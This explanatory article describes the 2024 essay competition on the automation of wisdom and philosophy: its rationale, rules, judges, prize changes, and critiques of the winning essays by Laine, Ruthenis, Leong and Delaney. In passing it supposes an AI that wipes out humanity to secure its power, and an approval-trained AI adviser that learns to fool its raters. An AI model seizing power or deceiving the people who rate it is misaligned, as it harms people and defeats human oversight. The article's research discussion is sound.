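# The 2024 Essay Competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy

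## What the competition asked for and how it was run

The Essay Competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy was a 2024 contest for writing about how AI systems might come to do wise and philosophical thinking, or help people do it. It had a $25,000 prize fund, 90 entries and fourteen winners. Owen Cotton-Barratt organised it. Forethought, a research organisation that publishes his work, describes him as a research consultant with a doctorate in mathematics and a past post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of human-level AI, hosted the competition. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started that project in 2014.

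Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), published on 16 April, announced the contest and explained why it was being held. The opinions in it are approximate and are the organisers' own. AI Impacts took no institutional position.

### The argument for the contest

The starting point is the fairly modest prediction that AI will take over more and more kinds of thinking. People will still set the direction of the world through their choices, and they choose better when they understand an issue and have good advice. Advanced AI will put them in new situations, some with high stakes. How well they cope will depend partly on how much careful human thought has gone into those situations. But Cotton-Barratt expects that at some point this will depend on how advanced, reliable and widespread automated thinking about new situations has become.

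The same progress that creates the new situations could also supply the good advice, provided that wisdom keeps pace with general cleverness as AI improves. It could fall behind, because two equally clever systems might differ in wisdom. The world would then get machines that are very good at carrying out plans before it got machines that are good at spotting which plans are mistakes. Cotton-Barratt argues only that this could happen and that few people were looking into it. That is probably enough to justify a $25,000 prize, though it would be a weak case for a large research programme.

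Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". His example of something smart but unwise is a plan in which each step is a clever choice given the one before, but the planner loses sight of the purpose and ends up working against the original goal. (A charity for the homeless might hire fundraisers to pay for beds, then publicists to help the fundraisers, then turn away the most troubled people because they make for bad publicity.) Wisdom in this sense also includes noticing that an old ontology (the set of concepts someone uses to describe a subject) had questionable assumptions built into it.

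He uses "philosophy" to mean trying to find answers by thinking things through when one cannot observe them, which he considers close to what academic philosophers mean by the word. The definition is broad and arguably includes pure mathematics, although a proof settles a mathematical question. He treats philosophical thinking as an important subcategory of the thinking that helps people act wisely, but says he is unsure whether the two make one topic, two topics or more.

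Cotton-Barratt's definition of philosophy suggests one reason the gap might open, though he does not draw the inference himself. Developers find it easiest to improve a system on tasks where they can score its answers, and philosophy, as he defines it, consists of questions whose answers they can't simply look up.

### Four dangers

Cotton-Barratt names four kinds of mistake that progress in this area might help prevent, two of which are human mistakes.

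The first is unwise human action. People sometimes make predictably unwise choices that they later regret, and these mistakes become more serious as the stakes rise. His example is decisions about AI development, where people will face something very new and have less experience to rely on. Advice from a trusted and wise AI system could make such errors less common.

Human philosophical errors are a separate danger, since a person can plan carefully from a mistaken philosophical view. The example given is the consciousness and rights of AI systems. A parliament might have to decide how much legal protection to give these systems, and a wrong theory of consciousness could lead it to give far too much or far too little. Automated philosophy, if it were good enough, might deepen people's understanding before the decision had to be made.

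The other two dangers come from AI systems acting on their own. The first is that an AI might act unwisely by its own standards. Cotton-Barratt imagines a system that wipes out humanity to secure its power and later, on reflection, wishes it hadn't. A wiser system might have held back. The second is that an AI might make a philosophical error. If superintelligent systems were in effect running the world, their views on obscure questions could have enormous consequences. Cotton-Barratt's example is acausal trade, the idea that two agents who can neither communicate nor affect one another might still cooperate, each doing what the other would want because each can work out how the other reasons. An AI could make a serious mistake by engaging in acausal trade if the idea makes no sense, or by refusing to if it is sound. Cotton-Barratt sees two possible remedies for this second danger. Researchers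 might make AI systems better at philosophy, or people might agree on which parts of their thinking they should not hand over to AI.

He declines to rank the four. The organisers had guesses about which was worst but were not confident in them, and they hoped entrants would do the analysis. They wanted the subject to get more attention partly because wiser AI might help with several dangers at once, and perhaps with others nobody has thought of yet.

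### Two objections

People who worry about AI risk often try not to do "capabilities work", research that makes AI systems more powerful in general. Making AI better at philosophy looks a lot like capabilities work. Cotton-Barratt replies "Maybe!" and grants that wisdom is a kind of capability and that high performance probably requires general abilities well beyond those of 2024. But he argues that the order in which abilities arrive matters, and that the problem may be at least partly one of differential technological development.

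That term means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues cite low-emission technologies as a case where this has already happened, since these are a lower-risk substitute for something harmful and have had preferential support. In a forum post about the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with setting out the idea in his book *Superintelligence*.

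The idea answers the objection to the contest only if there is some way to make AI wiser without making it cleverer by just as much. If every method that improves a model's philosophy improves its planning and persuasion equally, there is nothing to speed up selectively. Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim to know that a selective method exists, but he asks entrants the relevant question of how much various kinds of training and prompting help with wisdom or philosophy compared with other kinds of reasoning.

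A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that wisdom and human-centred ethics are independent, so a wiser system with bad goals would be more dangerous because it would make fewer mistakes in pursuing them. Cotton-Barratt called this a fair point and said that an entry on when wisdom does and does not make AI safer would be within scope.

The point tells most against the example of the AI that regrets wiping out humanity. That story works only if the AI has values that would, on reflection, count human extinction as a loss. Take those values away, and "avoiding large-scale errors" may just mean avoiding the errors that would have let humans stop it. The objection has less force against the first two dangers, where the AI gives advice and the goals are those of the people who ask for it. (Some of those people will have bad goals too, of course.)

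### Questions, rules and judges

Entrants could write on any question related to the topic. Cotton-Barratt suggested a good many, under four headings:

- **Automation of wisdom.** Which kinds of good thinking is it important to automate well and early? What traps await thinking that is smart but not wise, and could anyone build a metric for them?
- **Automation of philosophy.** Which kinds of philosophy do language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) do well, and which do they struggle with? How has their progress in philosophy compared with their progress on other tasks?
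- **Thinking ahead.** Which parts of the eventual research agenda could AI carry out in time, and what core would humans have to handle themselves? Might the problem go away by default?
- **Ecosystems.** Should this research live in universities, nonprofits or AI companies? What proofs, audits or track records would voters and decision-makers need before they could correctly trust an AI system's advice?

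One of Cotton-Barratt's questions about philosophy is what a "science of philosophy" would be like, in which researchers give models questions that are new to them, withhold the true answers and see which methods succeed. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of philosophy on which nobody can observe the answers. Researchers would need questions that philosophers have more or less settled, or a stand-in for the truth, such as agreement among experts.

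An entry could be of any length and in any format, provided its author had not published it before 2024. The organisers mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words, but said they would happily read a fictional business plan for a firm working on one of these problems. People could enter more than once. Winners had to make their work public, at least as a preprint, to collect the money. The deadline was 14 July, about three months after the announcement. The organisers admitted that this was tight for a thoroughly researched paper and suggested that academics submit the core of an argument and expand it later.

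Entrants could use AI but had to disclose how and how much, and the entry form asked for a statement of authorship that covered AI systems as well as people. For *Designing Artificial Wisdom* (2024), one of the winning entries, Jordan Arel asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to improve the proposal, liked the answer, and quoted it at length under the model's name. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the organisers report that only one of the 90 entries was plainly just the work of a language model.

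The judges were to ask four things of each entry:

1. Does it tackle an important facet of the topic?
2. Does it contain good analysis or valuable new ideas?
3. Is the writing clear, succinct and "epistemically appropriate" (roughly, no more confident than its arguments allow)?
4. Does it offer something the judges would be excited to see others build on or explore further?

Judging for the main prizes was to be blind to the authors' identities "insofar as this is feasible". The qualification was needed because people entered by sending a link, which could lead to a post already public under the author's name. In awarding the runner-up prizes, the judges could favour impressive work by people early in their careers, so the entry form included a question about career stage.

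Four people judged the competition. Andreas Stuhlmüller is the chief executive and a co-founder of Elicit, a company that uses AI to scale up careful reasoning, starting with science. Linh Chi Nguyen works on long-term risks from AI other than misalignment, particularly on how AI systems make decisions. Bradford Saad, a philosopher of mind then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had been studying the risk that future AI agents cause catastrophes by making philosophical errors, which is close to the fourth danger on Cotton-Barratt's list. David Manley teaches philosophy at the University of Michigan and has worked on semantics, ontology and epistemology. The announcement had also named Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy, but he withdrew from the formal judging because of timing. Saad did not judge Maria Avramidou's entry because the two had worked together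 on related research.

### Prizes and winners

The organisers had hoped to contact winners by mid-August, within four weeks of the deadline. They published the results on 28 October 2024. In between, they sent the winners feedback from the judges and let them revise, so some of the published essays differ from the ones the judges read. Rudolf Laine's single essay became three, and Chris Leong's became two. The judges' published comments are mostly about the original versions.

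The prize schedule changed as well, though the total did not.

| Prize | Planned in April | Awarded in October |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Third | none | $4,000 |
| Fourth | none | $3,000 |
| Best in category | four of $2,000 | none |
| Runner-up | four of $500 | ten of $500 |
| Total | $25,000 | $25,000 |

AI Impacts explains the changes to the prizes in a footnote. The judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, so the organisers divided $20,000 among those four according to the judges' average views. They spent the remaining $5,000 on runners-up because a good number of entries seemed to deserve something. They dropped the category prizes because the categories had turned out not to be very natural. Many entries belonged in several, and different people would have sorted them differently.

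The organisers also wanted to keep any promise that an entrant might reasonably have relied on, such as at least $2,000 for the best entry in a category. They could fairly say they had kept that one, because the top four covered all the categories and each won at least $3,000. The April schedule had six prizes of $2,000 or more and the October one had four, so two of the runners-up would probably have won $2,000 under the old rules, but four more people or teams won a prize under the new ones.

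The top four were:

- Rudolf Laine, *Wisdom, amortised optimisation, and AI*, in three parts ($7,000)
- Thane Ruthenis, *Towards the operationalization of philosophy & wisdom* ($6,000)
- Chris Leong, *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* and *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* ($4,000)
- Gabriel Recchia, *Should we just be building more datasets?* ($3,000)

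The ten runners-up, at $500 each, were:

- Jordan Arel, *Designing Artificial Wisdom: The Wise Workflow Research Organization*
- Richard Yetter Chappell, *Philosophy's Digital Future*
- Jimmy Alfonso Licon, *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future*
- Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg, *The Web of Belief*
- Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, *Wise AI support for government decision-making*
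- Jacob Sparks, *Machines and moral judgement*
- Maximilian Noichl, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: to orient ourselves in thinking*
- Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, *Cross-context deduction: on the capability necessary for LLM-philosophers*
- Maria Avramidou, *Evolutionary perspectives on AI values*
- Oscar Delaney, *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* (2024)

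## What wisdom and philosophy are, and whether AI should be wise

The organisers define wisdom by its result, avoiding large-scale errors, without saying what kind of thinking produces it. Anyone who wants to automate wisdom has to work that out. Three of the winning essays try to, and one of them concludes that developers should not make AI wise yet.

### Wisdom as good reuse

Rudolf Laine, who won first prize, starts from two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through the options when the problem arises, as a chess program does by working through possible continuations. Amortised optimisation means reusing what past search, trial or selection has found, as a neural network trained on many games does when it proposes a move immediately. The terms come from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post Beren Millidge wrote at the company Conjecture. Millidge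 borrowed the distinction from Bayesian statistics.

A direct optimiser in situation x picks the action y with the highest R(x, y), its estimate of how good y would be. More computing power at that moment helps because the optimiser can consider more actions or judge each one better. An amortised optimiser instead applies a function g(x) fitted to past cases. Most of the computation happens during the fitting, and each answer after that takes little.

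Laine claims that a lot of wisdom is amortised, meaning that people reuse solutions developed earlier. The Fuegians of South America, for example, make an arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools and six materials. No single person invented the method, or could have, because it developed as people copied and adjusted it over many generations. On Laine's account, a wise person is good at using existing solutions like this to make new ones.

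This also explains why wisdom is relevant to large-scale errors. The number of possible plans multiplies with every step, so nobody can search through all the long ones. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses networks trained on past games to suggest which moves to examine. A government planning for war thinks about allies and economies instead of individual divisions, and it learns mostly from history how allies and economies behave. This is probably the best argument in the essay, because it explains why experience should count more in big decisions than in small ones.

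David Manley, one of the judges, argued in comments published by AI Impacts that reuse can't be what separates wisdom from unwisdom, because people reuse old solutions both wisely and unwisely. (He was commenting on the original version of Laine's essay, which made a bolder claim about the link between wisdom and reuse.) One arrow-maker copies an old method because he knows that it has produced good arrows for generations and that a new design would probably be worse. Another copies it out of superstition. Some ideas also survive only because they are good at spreading. Laine himself gives an example of careless copying. The mathematician Paul Erdős supposedly touched walls as he walked, and other mathematicians took up the habit.

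Laine answers this kind of worry with the example of manioc, a root that slowly poisons people who don't prepare it in a laborious way. Someone who finds the work pointless and just boils the root will feel fine for years, then fall ill too late for anyone to connect the illness with the change. The villagers who keep to the old method can say only that people have always done it that way. Laine thinks they are still being reasonable, because the fact that something has worked repeatedly is itself a reason to do it. The successful people around them follow traditions, and they know of no one who did better by defying one.

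The answer is a good one for villagers who stay put, but they might move somewhere with a more poisonous variety of the root. They couldn't tell from past success when their method would stop working, whereas someone who knows about the poison could work that out. Laine accepts most of this. He says an old solution is worth reusing only if it is still relevant and if whatever process preserved it favoured something we want, and that judging this usually takes good reasoning. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the villagers wise, but it also has a practical side. Laine lists being hard to verify among the marks of wisdom, while Manley doubts that anyone should build AI systems whose insights people trust without seeing the reasoning.

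### Does reuse matter less when the world speeds up?

Old solutions go stale faster, relative to new ones, in a world that is changing quickly. Laine built a small model of this. Let I(s) be the amount of direct problem-solving effort in the world at time s, and let D(t − s) be the fraction of its results that are still relevant at the later time t. The stock of usable results is then

W(t) = ∫ I(s) D(t − s) ds, taken over all past times s up to t,

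and the ratio r = W/I tracks how good a bet reuse is compared with fresh search.

If effort grows exponentially at rate g and results lose relevance exponentially at rate k, the integral equals I(t)/(g + k), so r = 1/(g + k). If results lose 1% of their relevance a year and effort grows at 2% a year, r is 1/0.03, or about 33. If AI pushes growth up to 20%, r falls towards 1/0.21, or about 4.8, closing half of the remaining gap about every three years, and stays there as long as growth holds at 20%. Only the change in r is meaningful, because the units are arbitrary and neither 33 nor 4.8 marks a point where search overtakes reuse.

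Laine concludes from this that even radical growth would make accumulated wisdom less important but not irrelevant. That is right for steady exponential growth, but if the growth rate kept rising, as some people expect AI to make it do, 1/(g + k) would keep shrinking towards zero. Laine does say that the model is less useful for the period just after a very fast jump in AI abilities.

The ratio is higher for an individual than for the world as a whole. One of N equally powerful people commands only 1/N of the world's effort but can draw on nearly all of the stock, so that person's ratio is N times r. If effort grows because the population grows, this personal ratio rises in step with W. Laine uses this to explain why education has mattered more and more to individuals.

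Millidge returned to the question with Laine's essays in mind. In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), he expects amortised optimisation to dominate more and more, assuming a future in which many AI minds can pass skills to one another over very fast connections. He compares fresh search to a flow and amortised results to a stock of capital that depreciates as formats and languages drift, much as websites from the 1990s have stopped working. Better technology slows this depreciation. He also compares solved problems to a growing sphere, with new search happening only at its surface, which grows more slowly than its volume.

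Laine's formula shows what the sphere takes for granted. If the radius grows steadily and nothing goes stale, effort grows like t² and the stock like t³/3, so r is t/3 and rises forever. If the sphere grows exponentially instead, stock and effort grow at the same rate and r levels off. Slower depreciation doesn't rescue the argument either. With growth at 20%, cutting k from 1% all the way to zero raises r only from 4.8 to 5. So the sphere supports Millidge's forecast only if progress at the frontier ends up slower than exponential. (He calls the whole thing "ultimately speculative".)

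### Philosophy as finding new concepts

Reuse doesn't explain where good concepts come from, and Laine lists choosing the right frame for a problem among the things his account leaves out. Ruthenis's second-prize essay, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, is mostly about this. It defines philosophical reasoning as deriving a new ontology, a small set of concepts that splits a domain into parts people can study separately. For example, a chemist who has the concepts of atoms, molecules and reactions can mostly ignore economics. This would explain why solved philosophical problems stop counting as philosophy. Physics began as "natural philosophy" and became a separate field once it had its own concepts.

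Ruthenis borrows a formal version from the researcher John Wentworth. Call the details of some system L₁, L₂ and so on, and call the concepts H. The concepts are good ones if, once you know H, the details tell you nothing further about each other:

P(L | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

Suppose, for example, that a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably the 90% one, and the chance of a second head rises to 0.82. But if you already knew it was the 90% coin, the first head would not change the chance of a second. H here is the coin's bias, which accounts for everything the tosses have in common, and the remaining variation is due to chance.

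For Ruthenis, philosophical reasoning means finding an ontology, H. Using an H you already have to work out consequences, such as the global effects of an asteroid strike, is not philosophical reasoning, however clever the work is. You can recognize a bad ontology by its failure on new cases. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

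The judges were impressed by the essay's ambition but uneasy about nearly everything else. Bradford Saad thought the definition captured at best a fairly narrow aspect of philosophy. Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also argue about ontologies, for instance about whether strings are fundamental, and that questions pass from physics to philosophy of physics when no evidence could settle them even in principle, a criterion close to the organisers' own definition. Ruthenis's reply is that philosophy as a discipline looks for the ontology of reality as a whole, while physicists do the same kind of thinking about one part of it. But this would class a narrow philosophical question, such as what probability means in quantum mechanics, as physics.

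Manley also asked how the formula applies to a concept like "tree", which many incompatible detailed states can satisfy. For example, a tree can't have both exactly 10,000 leaves and exactly 10,001. If each Lᵢ is one such state, then learning that one holds reduces the probability of the others to zero, so they can't be independent. The objection doesn't seem to apply to the published version, though, because there the Lᵢ can be different trees, and the number of leaves on one doesn't rule out any number on another. Ruthenis leaves open a bigger difficulty, which is how to choose the Lᵢ, since working out which things to group together is already a good part of the philosophy.

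Linh Chi Nguyen found many claims "merely stated instead of argued for" and wanted the essay to engage with existing literature. Saad thought it lacked a deep familiarity with the history of philosophy. Both judges asked people to read the essay critically, which is unusual for a $6,000 winner. Ruthenis later revised it.

### Wisdom as knowing where your own habits lead

Ruthenis treats wisdom separately, as predicting what will really happen to someone who relies on a given rule of thumb. This reverses the direction of the rule itself, which goes from an outcome you want to an action that should cause it.

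Suppose you are reading in bed at one in the morning and have to be up early. One more chapter will take fifteen minutes, and losing fifteen minutes of sleep hardly matters. That is just as true at 1:15, so you keep going, and at 6:40 you are still reading. A week later you are in the same position, and the estimate still looks fine taken by itself. The wise move is to remember what happened the last time you trusted it and turn off the light.

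Another of Ruthenis's cases is a pacifist who can earn a million dollars each time they take a pill that makes them 1% more willing to kill, with no limit on how many they take. They plan to stop at ten and give the money to charity. But after ten pills they will be more willing to kill, and may see nothing wrong with taking twenty.

These cases fit the organisers' definition well, because each step is sensible but the combined result is a disaster. Manley thought the account also made finer distinctions than Laine's. It explains why GPT-1, an early language model made by amortised optimisation, wasn't wise, and it is compatible with someone working out a piece of wisdom from scratch, without stored experience.

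If wisdom is just another technique for making plans that succeed, Ruthenis expects capable AI systems to acquire it regardless of efforts like this competition. That wisdom wouldn't protect people from their own instructions. An AI told to earn as much money as possible by any means would be wise about how to do that, but it wouldn't question the order unless someone had designed it to. Ruthenis therefore wants AI that can refuse unwise commands, but notes that the designers would need some philosophical competence to see why they should build it that way.

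### The case for leaving AI unwise

An AI that overrules people because it is wiser than they are is roughly what Oscar Delaney wants to avoid. The argument of *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a runner-up, has four steps:

1. Wisdom is best understood as intuition, "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics".
2. It is easy to report an intuition but hard to show the grounds for it, so other people have to take it on faith.
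3. Humans must be able to check the reasoning behind whatever early advanced AI proposes, because they can't yet be sure of its aims or its judgement.
4. So developers should, for now, build AI that reasons carefully in the open, and leave wisdom until later.

Delaney compares a "Peter Singer AI", which would work out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps that anyone can check, with a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights nobody can verify. People would still supply the moral intuitions. Once they had good grounds to trust the AI, they might let it make important decisions without explaining itself.

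Philosophers who study wisdom give Step 1 little support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), they broadly agree that a wise person has a good grasp of how to live well, but disagree about whether that grasp is justified belief, knowledge or understanding. Aristotle considered the ability to deliberate well the mark of practical wisdom. Jason Swartwood compares wisdom to a firefighter's expertise, which sounds like Delaney's view, but Swartwood's model includes deliberation as well as intuition. The entry also stresses that people go to the wise for advice, and that someone who decides well but can't explain what others should do doesn't fully fill that role.

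Delaney's reason for step 1 was that the organisers' definition made wisdom too much like plain good thinking. The complaint is fair, but philosophers usually distinguish wisdom by its subject matter, how to live, and on that view a wise person can reason as explicitly as anyone else.

Without step 1, the argument is a sensible warning against building AI whose judgements people have to take on trust, but it no longer has much to do with wisdom. Nguyen made a related criticism. She liked seeing the competition's premise questioned, but thought a fuller essay would have asked what the organisers found appealing about wisdom and whether some related property would be good to promote in AI.

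Step 2 is too strong, because a good track record can justify trusting an intuition that nobody can explain. If a doctor's hunches about which patients are in danger keep turning out right, a hospital has reason to act on them. This works only where we can find out the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry, which Matt Stichter discusses, that people need feedback to develop a skill, but it is hard to tell whether one is getting moral questions right. Delaney's argument is therefore strongest for philosophy in the organisers' sense, where there is no outcome to check.

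Manley was the judge most sympathetic to Delaney's essay, and recommended it as a counterbalance to Laine's. He wrote that if an AI becomes very good at philosophy, people will probably want to inspect its whole chain of reasoning instead of trusting its hunches, and that the more they can inspect, the more the AI will improve human thinking too. He had doubts about wise AI, but thought systems that reason carefully and legibly about human values might be an exception.

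A reader of Delaney's post restated the proposal in technical terms, saying that an AI that is superhuman at faithful written reasoning would be better than one that reaches wise judgements in a single pass through its network. This depends on the reasoning being faithful. Delaney observes that people often make up the reasons for their intuitions afterwards, and an AI's written reasoning could have the same fault. The plan also leaves the moral intuitions to humans, and two of the organisers' four dangers were human mistakes. If an AI reasons carefully from a bad intuition, its answer will be well argued but still bad, although people could at least see where it came from.

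Philosophers also disagree about whether a wise person must be good, which matters more for AI than their disagreement about intuition. Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply evil person could be wise, and Laine likewise says that wisdom doesn't imply moral goodness. If Whitcomb is right, the LessWrong commenter's worry about wiser systems with bad goals was reasonable, and having an AI show all its reasoning would help only if people could spot the bad goals in that reasoning.

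### The 2024 claims about language models

Laine and Ruthenis both made claims about what the language models of 2024 could not do. Laine called them "bad at anything like finding paradigm shifts". His evidence was that, although many people used them, nobody had credited one as the main source of the idea behind a breakthrough even the size of a decent research paper. Ruthenis went further in an essay that AI Impacts (2024) published that October, arguing that language models hold huge stores of concepts that humans worked out for them but cannot derive new ones.

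Mathematics has advanced a long way since then. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Decades of work had lowered the best known figure from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes a counterexample that Anthropic posted on 2 December, which settles a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.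 One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results show that language models can be the main source of a breakthrough. Laine had said they couldn't, but only about the models of his day. The results also support his prediction that AI would automate work whose quality is easy to judge, such as a lot of mathematics, before philosophy and business decisions.

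The three results don't show whether AI can find new paradigms or ontologies, because all three answer questions that people had already posed, in terms people had already defined. A proof that answers an old question can introduce new concepts, but it doesn't have to.

Even so, the AI proofs are a problem for Ruthenis's argument. The essay treats deriving concepts as the hard part of research, a job for whole fields of science, and applying them as something any competent researcher can do. Yet mathematicians had worked for decades on the matrix exponent and the invariant subspace problem without settling either. If the proofs needed new concepts, then AI can form them and Ruthenis's claim about language models is false. If they didn't, then some work with existing concepts is far harder than the essay allows. By Ruthenis's own standard, a good ontology has to work on cases other than the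 one that prompted it, so mathematicians could check whether the proofs contain new ideas and whether those ideas help with other problems.

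## Proposals for training wise AI and for using AI in philosophy

After reading the entries, David Manley thought that people who want to automate wisdom or philosophy could have either of two goals. They might want to improve human thinking, for instance by helping people understand their own values or design better institutions, which an AI can do without being wise itself. Or they might want the AI to be wise, or to reach philosophical conclusions on people's behalf. In his closing comments, published by AI Impacts, he says the essays made him more optimistic that someone could build a wise AI, but also hesitant about whether anyone should. He thinks people most need AI's help with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and he expects tools for human reasoning to help more with that than wise AI would.

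### Four ways to train a wise adviser

*An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, by Chris Leong, compares four ways to make a wise AI adviser. Such advisers fall under both goals, because they are meant to improve human decisions and would have to be wise to do so.

Imitation learning trains a separate model on each of several people the developers consider wise, so that users can consult the models and have them argue with one another. The direct approach is the ordinary way of making a chatbot. People write sample answers and rate the model's own answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. In the principled approach, researchers work out what wisdom is and then build an AI that advises accordingly. In the scattergun approach, a model chooses maxims and anecdotes from a fixed stock to show the user.

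Leong calls these ratings "hot-takes":

| Approach | Power | Feasibility | Risk that the model learns to fool its raters | Generalisation to new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Depends on who agrees to take part | Basic training is easy, but accurate copies and good data may be hard to get | Lower | Likely very good |
| Direct | High | High | High | Debatable |
| Principled | High in theory, much lower if the theory is incomplete | Very low | Lower than for direct training, though people still rate how well the AI follows the principles | Perhaps the best if anyone finished the theory, with huge blind spots otherwise |
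| Scattergun | Low | High | Limited, because the model can only choose among fixed texts | Rather poor |

Leong prefers imitation largely because an AI trained on approval may learn to fool its raters. Suppose you ask an AI whether to take a risky job, and your wording makes it obvious that you want to. Training on approval pushes the AI towards saying yes, and it may be years before you find out whether that was wise. An AI trained to imitate your cautious old teacher is supposed to say whatever the teacher would say, and you can phone the teacher to check. If the teacher is dead, developers can leave some of the teacher's writings out of training and test how well the AI predicts them.

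Leong also expects imitation to work well in new situations. When you choose a person to copy, you also choose how they reason about unfamiliar problems and whether they notice that a problem is unfamiliar. Users would probably also trust the copies less blindly, because the copies would often disagree.

Leong also argues that an AI does less harm by fooling us about what someone would say than by fooling us about what is true. That is doubtful if you picked that person because you meant to follow their advice. The argument from checking is better, but it only shows that developers can tell whether a copy is accurate. They still have to decide who is wise, which takes much the same judgement that makes ratings unreliable in the direct approach. Leong replies that direct training involves the same subjectivity but hides it. That seems fair, since with a copy you at least know whose judgement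 you are getting.

Bradford Saad nominated Leong's entry for a top prize because it weighed rival proposals and the obstacles to each. Linh Chi Nguyen wasn't convinced that imitation was the best approach. Leong had also written the whole entry in bullet points, which Nguyen thought often hide gaps in an argument. The published version gives imitation less emphasis.

By May 2025 Leong, who posts on LessWrong as Chris_Leong, still considered imitation particularly promising but no longer treated it as the only path to pursue. Leong thought that many approaches looked reasonable and that nobody had investigated them enough to choose between them. Leong had also come to think that people should work on theory and practice at the same time, because those who wait for a finished theory can miss a practical problem that would make the project fail. *Wise AI Wednesdays*, a series of posts Leong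 started that month, is still mainly about AI advisers rather than AI agents that act directly in the world.

### Could wisdom feed on itself?

Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggests that AI companies are making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. It suggests they might do better to aim for a wisdom explosion, in which a system repeatedly improves its own wisdom until it exceeds the human level. Leong would prefer this system to be a group of people and AIs, perhaps spread over several organisations, rather than a single AI.

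Leong's case for this depends on who benefits. Powerful AI spreads because researchers publish their methods and companies struggle to keep spies out. It helps reckless people most, since they race ahead while responsible people are still working out what to do. Leong expects wisdom to favour the responsible. Reckless people are less likely to want it, and would find it harder to start the process because the humans in the system must already be somewhat wise. If they did become wiser, they might realise how foolish they had been. Relatively weak models might also be enough, since the wisest people are not all exceptionally intelligent.

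Leong thinks such an explosion could happen because wise people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. Each gain in wisdom should therefore make the next one easier.

This is the weakest premise. A group of advisers that shares a blind spot will tend to approve of advice with the same blind spot, and could grow more confident with every round without growing wiser. Something outside the group has to correct it. An AI learning mathematics can check itself against known answers. Leong grants that this makes intelligence much easier to train, but says careful developers of wise AI can use similar methods. According to the companion essay on training approaches, though, people can typically validate wisdom only by looking at many kinds of situation over long periods. If it took five years to find out whether one round of improvement had worked,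 ten rounds would take fifty years, which is too slow to be much of an explosion.

The premise about weak models also had problems. Leong concedes in a footnote that OpenAI's o1, a model that gave better answers when it reasoned for longer, made it less likely that a wisdom explosion could come before an intelligence explosion. He later raised two more worries in LessWrong comments under the heading *If this timeline is correct, what do you think people should do?* He wrote that the plan might have come too late, and that wisdom might also be a bottleneck for AI capabilities, in which case supplying it would speed up the progress it was meant to make safer.

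### Metacognition

One difficulty with the scattergun approach is that maxims conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in the right circumstances, but you can't tell from the maxims which one applies. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues build their account of wisdom around this difficulty. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't settle, for example because the values involved have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes.

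In their account, a wise person needs both a stock of strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal procedures, and metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. The person uses metacognition to find the information that a strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and check whether the result makes sense. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. She is wise because she notices that her extensive medical knowledge isn't enough in this case.

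Johnson and colleagues believe that AI most lacks metacognition. Language models often output an invented answer instead of "I don't know", and they estimate the strength of their own evidence poorly. More examples of good decisions might not fix this, because ordinary training scores a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. A model could learn to give a wise person's answers without learning how to choose between strategies.

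This is a problem for Leong's preferred approach, since a copy might match its original on familiar questions and then fail on a new one. Leong's plan partly addresses this by asking the people being copied to write out reasoning so basic that they would normally skip it. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model to identify which strategy a case calls for and then carry it out, or rewarding it only when the strategy and the answer are both right. They also consider the possibility that no amount of training would be enough and the design of the models would have to change. The article reports no experiments.

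They want tests of wisdom to cover the reasoning as well as the result, and a study from August 2026 gives a good reason for this. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* compares language models with human experts on assessments of how well people function, and on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the awareness that one might be wrong. The models averaged 41.4 for humility and the experts 29.0. But in both groups, the decisions of higher scorers were no more consistent with their own assessments than those of lower scorers.

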